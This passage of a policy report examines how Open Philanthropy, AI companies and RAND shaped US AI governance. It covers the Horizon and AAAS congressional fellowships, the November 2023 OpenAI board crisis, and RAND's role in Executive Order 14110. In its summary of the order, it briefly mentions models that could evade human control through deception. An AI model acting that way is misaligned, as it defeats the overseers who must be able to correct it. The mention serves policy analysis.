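Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and that its fellows disagreed about that risk. According to a Google document found by Politico and last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The programme would also be ideologically diverse, according to the same document, and candidates would not need to share any particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this wording.

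Open Philanthropy (2022) put the point more strongly in another notice that year, which invited applications for the second cohort on a forum for effective altruists and listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" as a selection criterion. Those fellows were due to start in early or mid-2023, so some of them were probably in their posts when Politico published its report.

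A person might share a funder's view that AI policy is very important and still find its forecasts of extinction silly. But a programme that asked for alignment was not neutral about what its fellows cared about, and advertising on that forum would have attracted sympathetic applicants even without a test of belief. Zwetsloot's denial may describe Horizon's later practice better than its selection of fellows in 2022.

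By late 2025 some AI safety advocates were making the opposite complaint. Samin wrote in *Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the same forum, that Horizon people were "not x-risk-pilled", meaning not convinced that AI threatens human survival. Other users replied that some fellows were convinced and some were not. These are a few people's impressions and weak evidence about the fellows of 2023, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Horizon was reliably placing people convinced of that threat in congressional offices.

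### The fellows whom AI companies helped to fund

Seven weeks after the first report, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a similar programme with different backers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had placed scientists in Congress for 50 years, had added six AI fellows that autumn. About 35 per cent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

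The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Over dinner in July, he suggested to the head of AAAS that Congress could not wait until the next year's class for AI specialists. He then asked friends who ran technology companies to contribute. Google and OpenAI had never given money to AAAS before. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows went.

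| | Horizon fellows | AAAS AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for the first cohort | About 35 per cent from five AI companies, the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Backers' interest in AI rules | The main donor held a stake in Anthropic and wanted policy against catastrophic risk | The companies would have to obey the rules |
| Choice of office | Fellow and host choose each other | AAAS says the companies had no influence |
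| Senate hosts in late 2023 | Blumenthal, Heinrich, Rounds, Young | Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly, the Banking Committee |
| Tim Stretton's view | Conflict of interest | Conflict of interest |

Stretton judged both programmes by the same standard, and compared the AAAS fellows to Banking Committee staff paid by Bank of America. By his test, the AAAS programme had the simpler conflict, because the companies paying for staff were the ones Congress might regulate. Horizon's conflict was less direct, since it involved a shareholder's foundation and a promise to give away the profits. However, the five companies supplied only about a third of the AAAS programme's money, and they disagreed about licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted it, while Google and IBM had asked for something else.

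Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the AI fellowship, and Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, feared that the company money would draw Congress away from rules on biased and inaccurate systems. Others had much the same worry about Horizon.

Only Horizon's fellows faced questions about their beliefs. Critics of the AAAS programme assumed that companies wanted to protect their profits. Horizon's critics suspected a profit motive too, but also described its backers as zealots. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told Politico that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore better coordinated than their opponents. Horizon's critics are harder to answer because a donor can sell shares or promise to give away the returns, but cannot easily prove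 that its grantees think independently.

TechCongress, another fellowship, tried to be stricter about funding and applicants. It started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it had given up corporate funding. He was also wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. But Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000, according to Impala's grant database profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

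Companies could also reach congressional staff without fellows. In June 2026 a nonprofit linked to the technology industry flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. A few days in Texas give a company less access than a year-long fellowship in a senator's office gives its funder, but it would be odd to bar funders with an interest in the outcome from backing fellows while letting companies pay for trips like this.

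### How conservative outlets took up the story

The critics in Politico's first report were mainly AI researchers and people who worked on government ethics. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would act on AI only once before losing interest, so time spent on extinction risk would use up the chance to deal with present harms. In September the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups had briefed congressional staff on AI and civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. These critics wanted Congress to regulate AI companies, and they worried that Open Philanthropy would make that harder.

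*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune's newsletter four days after the report, took the same view. It presented the fellows as another way for Silicon Valley to buy influence, and cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The $3 million for Horizon's first cohort was small by comparison, though fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

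The right-wing press interpreted the story differently. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeated Raji's warning that licensing would entrench a few companies. Raji had wanted better regulation, but the magazine used her warning to argue against regulation. It concluded that Open Philanthropy was using fear to justify "more government control", a tactic it called authoritarian. It also misreported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, repeated Politico's list of agencies and committees and the complaint that existential risk was distracting lawmakers from more urgent problems.

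Two years later, the argument had moved from licensing to export controls, which limit the sale of advanced computer chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered fellows' work on these controls. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described work "supporting export controls". The profile is firmer evidence of a fellow's part in policy than anyone has produced for licensing, because Horizon itself published it.

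The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it, so the fellow's role was unclear, as in Blumenthal's case. The newspaper quoted Stretton's 2023 criticism of Horizon but left out his comments on the AAAS fellows and the five companies. It counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

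### Horizon's growth to 2026

Horizon continued to place fellows in government despite the dispute. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from early that year. TechCongress had 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*, all of them in Congress, while Horizon also places fellows in agencies and think tanks. By July Horizon was recruiting for 2027. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, among recent hosts.

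Horizon's placements suggest that many congressional offices either did not mind its link to Open Philanthropy or needed the help too much to refuse. If the link had become an embarrassment, Horizon should have found it harder to place people, especially with Republicans. But an office could welcome a free AI specialist and still oppose licensing, so the placements are only indirect evidence about support for licensing.

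Horizon's funding has also grown, and its sources are hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023. More than $17 million came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend grants. The filings name the organisation that manages the account but not the person who recommended the grant, so the public cannot tell whether Moskovitz and Tuna's share was higher than the 39 per cent that came from Good Ventures.

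Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policies. Horizon also says it takes no money from companies or governments, according to a June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a website about grants. These rules would block donations from Microsoft or Google, but not from a rich individual with shares in an AI company, which was the situation that had worried Stretton. The rules also do not meet Skaggs's demand for full disclosure, because much of the money comes through accounts with unnamed owners.

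Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped Congress would one day employ enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. In 2026, just after two House members released a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argued that Congress still needed to build up its own expertise and rely less on fellows and industry briefings.

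## The OpenAI board crisis and how it was blamed on effective altruism

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's report on Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows. Altman was the industry's most prominent supporter of licensing. Two of the four directors who dismissed him had close ties to effective altruism. He was back within five days. By then many people in the technology industry were blaming the movement for nearly destroying OpenAI, although the directors had barely explained their decision.

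### From the dismissal to Altman's return

A nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all humanity" (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft had pledged $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Altman sat on the board with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors, who owned no shares in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET. Any four of the six directors could remove the chief executive.

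Sutskever and the independent directors fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

Sutskever remembers the directors discussing a proposal on Saturday for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The talks soon ended. McCauley later testified that the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

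Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that it stood by its decision to force Altman out, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.

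On Monday about 700 OpenAI employees, nearly the whole company, threatened in a letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. The employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had disrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back, and the news was public by Wednesday. Toner and McCauley left the board. Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman wrote a week later that Sutskever would not be a director.

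### Which directors had ties to effective altruism

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave the popular explanation its name when he wrote that if Altman's dismissal was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down. The coup account is right only if effective altruists controlled the board's decision and dismissed Altman because they thought he was developing AI too fast or too carelessly.

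Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published while Altman was still out, described Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as having "deep ties" to effective altruism and Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to the movement. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded a day later in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He accepted Semafor's account of Toner and McCauley but found almost no evidence for its claims about D'Angelo and Sutskever.

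| Director | Evidence of a tie to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Documented: had worked at Open Philanthropy and other EA-linked groups | Voted for it after Sutskever brought her his concerns |
| Tasha McCauley | Documented: on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Alleged: had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his company Asana | Voted for it, and probably asked Sutskever for written evidence |
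| Ilya Sutskever | Alleged: feared the dangers of very advanced AI | Voted for it, after considering it for at least a year |

Lovely asked several long-standing effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none of them thought he was one. Users of the movement's main online forum had mentioned Toner 87 times and McCauley 24 times, but never D'Angelo. Sutskever worried about machines smarter than people, but Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had too. OpenAI had made the opposite error in September, when it told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

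Toner and McCauley therefore had two of the board's six votes. Dismissing Altman required both of their votes as well as D'Angelo's and Sutskever's, so the two women's reasons for voting as they did still matter. Sutskever testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several other directors had left.

### Why the board acted

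Early reports supported the coup account. Bloomberg cited an unnamed source who said that the board and Altman had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. But Shear (2023), writing early on Monday, denied that the board had removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and would not have accepted without its support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had publicly argued for slower AI development that September, so his appointment did little to rebut suspicions of a plot to slow OpenAI down. His account of the directors' reasons was better evidence against a plot, although it was second-hand.

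The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the previous board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted hastily, without giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

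Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of Altman's return, oversaw this review, and OpenAI never released the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, later complained that the firm had not told the public what happened, though she was not a neutral source, as a close associate of Elon Musk and a witness for his side. But the summary cleared the old directors of the charge of a safety coup, and OpenAI's new leaders had no obvious reason to protect them from it. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

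In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. In October 2023, she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board.

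Toner had an obvious interest in defending her decision. The evidence from Musk's lawsuit is more useful because it includes sworn testimony from people with different interests. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission. Part of Sutskever's October 2025 testimony is public in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

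At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever valued his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had strong financial reasons to protect the company and its chief executive, which makes his evidence against Altman more credible. Toner testified that it was Sutskever who approached her with his concerns, and he said that the two of them had not spoken often that year. At one point he had supported removing her from the board, because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper praising Anthropic. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that Toner led a plot.

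Other witnesses described much the same behaviour. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Zilis's recollection that the whole board had objected to not being told about ChatGPT in advance. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and real doubts about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. Altman disputed all this and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose,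 so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors.

Safety came into the dispute mostly because the directors thought Altman had been dishonest about it. Toner accused him of giving them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Sutskever accused him in a memo of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley testified that the board doubted its control over the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe will probably be less forgiving of a chief executive who misleads the board about safety checks, so Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may well have influenced their votes, but that is very different from planning to slow AI down.

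The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people it named and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. When asked why the process was rushed, he blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Within days, Murati wanted Altman back because she did not trust the way the board had handled his firing.

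The Anthropic talks are the best evidence for the coup account. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the proposed merger, but that the other directors were much more supportive and Toner seemed the most supportive of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had initiated the talks. He also confirmed that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Few company directors would say this, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but he was sure that she was wrong in this case.

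Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, returned to the connection in that deposition. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's link to it, and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. Sutskever said the talks with Anthropic took place on the weekend after the dismissal, when the directors had no permanent chief executive and were losing their staff. The talks would be more damning if they had begun before the dismissal. D'Angelo did not oppose the merger either, so support for it was not limited to people with ties to the movement.

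### How people read it that week

Hardly any of this was public in November 2023. Journalists had one sentence about candour, a few anonymous briefings and a list of the directors' affiliations. FTX's founder had been convicted two weeks earlier, which made it easy to see the crisis as another scandal for effective altruism. Roberts (2023) drew the parallel with FTX on the Monday, in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. He admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis, but thought it "a safe bet" that the movement would emerge even less popular.

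Semafor described the crisis as the movement's second in a year. Its reporter argued that effective altruists were detached from practical expertise and "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The later testimony supports the charge that the board acted clumsily, but not the claim that this was because its members were detached from practical expertise. Lovely noted that half of the people who dismissed Altman had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars. He also pointed out that Semafor had brought up Sam Bankman-Fried without telling readers that Bankman-Fried had put $10 million into Semafor.

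In Semafor's report, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, said that the crisis showed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor took this as a sign that one of the movement's main backers was having doubts about running companies on its principles.

But because Tallinn used the word "voluntary", his remark is at least as good an argument for binding rules as it is against the people who wanted them. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, and its independent members had no shares to lose. It could not make the dismissal last a week, because employees and a large investor could threaten to take the company apart. An agency that withdrew OpenAI's licence would not have had to persuade 700 employees to stay.

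Toner and McCauley reached that conclusion themselves in The Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". European lawmakers then negotiating the EU's AI law had said much the same during the crisis, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023).

An opponent of licensing could reply that the board had shown what happens when a few powerful but inexperienced people act on thin evidence, and that a licensing agency might do the same to a whole industry. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any regulator with discretion to refuse permission. Procedures such as hearings and appeals, neither of which Altman had before his dismissal, exist to deal with it.

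### What lawmakers said

There is little direct evidence that the crisis changed any lawmaker's mind. POLITICO's *Altman’s OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking* reports that, of the senators most involved in AI, only Mike Rounds commented, and he praised Altman's insight into the development of AI. Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal did not respond to requests for comment, while Todd Young and Josh Hawley declined.

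Blumenthal and Hawley, the sponsors of the licensing framework, kept quiet, but their silence is poor evidence of whether the story embarrassed them. They may have chosen to wait because the facts were changing every few hours and Congress was away for Thanksgiving.

The Daily Wire reported that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told CNBC on 27 November that OpenAI's board should tell the public what its safety concerns were. Khanna said he might join a letter demanding more transparency or even hold a hearing. He was reacting partly to rumours about an unreleased OpenAI system called Q*. Like proponents of the coup account, he assumed that the directors had safety concerns, but he wanted to hear them and did not treat them as a reason to distrust people who worried about safety.

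Axios (2023) predicted that turmoil at the top of the leading AI companies would further convince lawmakers of the need for regulation, and that Altman's dismissal would remind them not to depend on one man for their understanding of AI. Axios made this prediction before Altman returned, and it named no member of Congress who had changed position.

### How the crisis could have weakened licensing

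The crisis damaged the credibility of safety advocates in the technology industry and the press. Armstrong, Roberts and Semafor show this, as does Tallinn's need to comment. The damage may have spread to Congress through lobbyists, donors and newspapers, but the senators' recorded responses do not show it.

The crisis also gave opponents of regulation a simple story, that effective altruists got control of the leading AI company and nearly destroyed it. OpenAI's lawyers were still using part of that story in 2025, and Ted Cruz later used McCauley's name against AI safety advocates. Nobody has shown that the story won over any member of Congress who would otherwise have supported licensing, and Cruz had declared his opposition to AI regulation before the crisis.

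Safety advocates also lost influence inside OpenAI, which is the best documented of the effects. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board by the end of November. In May 2024, the company also lost Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its team for controlling very advanced AI. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Rosie Campbell worked on another safety team until OpenAI dissolved it later that year. She testified in 2026 that the new directors had lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

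These departures could have mattered for licensing, because OpenAI was one of the few large companies that had asked for it. Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were on OpenAI's board, and after November he no longer had to answer to them. But the testimony that has become public is about his honesty and management, not what OpenAI asked Congress for, so it does not show whether any of the three had encouraged him to support licensing or would have objected if he had stopped.

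## RAND, the 2023 executive order and the inquiries that followed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eighteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The order gave the government much of the information that supporters of licensing wanted it to have, but no power to refuse AI developers a license. Reporters and members of Congress soon asked how much of the order had come from the RAND Corporation, whose president, Jason Matheny, supported licensing. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023.

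### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long in the Federal Register and covers workers, civil rights, consumer protection and visas as well as dangerous models. The reporting rules for developers take up about one page of section 4, which deals with safety and security.

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company with such a model had to report:

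- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the order also set a temporary test based on computing power. The rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations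 in about twelve days. Real training runs use well below full capacity, so a month would be more realistic.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, told the Senate that September that 10^26 operations was several times more than any AI system had needed so far. The rule therefore probably covered no existing model when Biden signed it.

Biden used the Defense Production Act as his legal authority, which let him act without Congress. The 1950 law gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. But LawAI's conclusion that a robust licensing regime would need new legislation applied to him too, and he did not try to create such a regime.

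If a company above the threshold finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the order requires it to send the government that test result and describe what it has done about the problem. The company can then release the model immediately, because nothing in section 4 lets the Commerce Department forbid the release or stop the training.

The order was even more cautious about open-weight models, on which Biden requested only a public consultation and a report. He also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction, which could have led to stronger rules. A critic could reasonably have seen the reporting rules as a first step towards licences, since an agency has to know who is training large models before it can license them. But any later president could revoke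 the order, as Trump did in January 2025.

### Alstott's private proposal and Open Philanthropy's grants

Alstott had been promoting AI licensing in Congress for months. He had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND as a senior information scientist, and Politico described him as a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April 2023, four weeks before Altman's Senate testimony, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

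Some people in Congress had therefore read a licensing plan before Altman made the idea famous. The figure of 40 comes from Alstott, and Politico did not say which offices received the document or whether Blumenthal's was one of them.

Alstott wrote that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted privacy because the document was not yet final. That is plausible, since congressional staff often read unfinished drafts from outsiders. But the proposal was ready enough to send to 40 staff members, so critics should have had a chance to answer it.

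That same month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI". In May it gave RAND another $10 million for work on biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. He had publicly recommended licensing, including in The Washington Post. In September he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

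Hiday said the grants did not affect RAND's recommendations and that its guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest.

The dates partly support Hiday. Alstott already had a detailed plan in the month of the first grant, and by his own account had shown it widely, so he had probably made up his mind before RAND could spend the money. Matheny's views were even older. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". Open Philanthropy was more likely funding people who already agreed with it than paying them to change their minds.

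But RAND's guidelines do not address the influence a donor can gain by giving millions of dollars to people who already share its concerns. Those people can hire more researchers and produce more reports than opponents without such a donor, even if nobody alters any findings.

### What RAND wrote for the White House

In mid-December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had helped write the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the report in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, Politico found that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny openly acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

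In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked. This is consistent with his earlier acknowledgement if he knew about the work but left it to his staff. However, initial recommendations are a smaller contribution than substantial drafts, and none of these accounts quotes the drafts.

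Officials writing a long order on a technical subject usually ask experts for advice, and sometimes for wording. They remain free to reject it, so RAND's help was not improper in itself. But readers of the order could not see which experts had helped or who funded them. People at RAND apparently had doubts as well. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report from that December, mentions scrutiny within RAND of the Open Philanthropy money.

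### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

As part of his case against RAND, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it. The table compares the recommendations in Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) with section 4 of the order.

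| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Did the order adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Require owners of large computing clusters to report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Required owners to report clusters, and proposed that cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers; set no security standard for clusters | Partly |
| Require developers of models above 10^26 operations to protect them from theft | Required developers above 10^26 operations to report what protection they had | Partly |
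| Have independent assessors examine these models before training, during it and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results | No |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing comparable | No |
| Require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to check their customers | Encouraged sellers to screen customers, and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make their grantees use sellers that did | Partly |
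| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening under the same funding condition, without a set length | Partly |

Cruz's claim is wrong. The order addressed the subjects of four recommendations but adopted none of them in full. In most cases, it required reporting or offered an incentive instead of requiring the recommended action.

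The executive order weakened one of Alstott's suggestions, which was to cover computing clusters of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. The order set its threshold at 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could perform very roughly one to four thousand trillion operations a second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so reaching the threshold would have taken something like 25,000 to 100,000 of them. A company could therefore own a cluster several times the size Alstott suggested without having to report it.

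The order's largest omission was independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He said that models which proved insufficiently safe "could be held" until their developers fixed them. He did not call this licensing in his testimony, but it would have worked like a licence if an agency had the power to hold a model back. The order left the testing to the developers and gave nobody that power. Cruz's claim was therefore most misleading about this recommendation, which was the closest to a licence.

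Much of section 4 also has no counterpart in Alstott's testimony. These parts cover labels for AI-generated content, AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, security reviews of federal data, and a national security memorandum. His recommendations mainly concern two of the section's eight parts.

### What a match can prove

Even if all six had matched, that would have been weak evidence that RAND was responsible. The most suggestive detail is that both texts use the figure of 10^26 operations, which two groups working separately might not have chosen. But it was the first power of ten above anything that companies had built, so it was an obvious starting point for a rule about future models. By 19 September the White House had probably been working on the order for some time. Alstott may have given officials the figure or learned it from them, or both may have heard it from someone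 else.

Some of the shared ideas were older than the dispute. Biden's provision on foreign cloud customers extended an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. For synthetic DNA, Biden told officials to draw on "existing United States Government guidance". The White House could have included both provisions without speaking to RAND.

RAND's statement that it provided expertise is better evidence than the resemblance, because it shows that RAND had some part in the order. Measuring that part would require comparing RAND's drafts with the White House's own earlier versions. RAND's influence was considerable if a rule first appeared in its draft and Biden signed it almost unchanged, but much smaller if officials had already chosen the rule and asked RAND to suggest a threshold.

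RAND's president and one of its senior scientists wanted licences, and RAND staff helped with the order, but the order did not require them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy's grantees could dictate federal policy, though it does not show that they lacked influence. Biden probably had no legal power to create a full licensing regime, and the people at RAND may have known this and asked only for what he could give them.

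Alstott may also have influenced members of Congress, who did have that power. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott was one of three witnesses that day, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), so it is hard to tell how much his testimony in particular affected Romney. But the remark shows that a warning of catastrophe from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy could still impress a Republican senator in September 2023.

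### The House Science Committee's letter

The next inquiry came from Congress on 14 December 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, about the AI Safety Institute that NIST was setting up. The institute would write technical guidance and pay outside groups for research. The signatories were the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, and the party leaders of two of its subcommittees, Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee.

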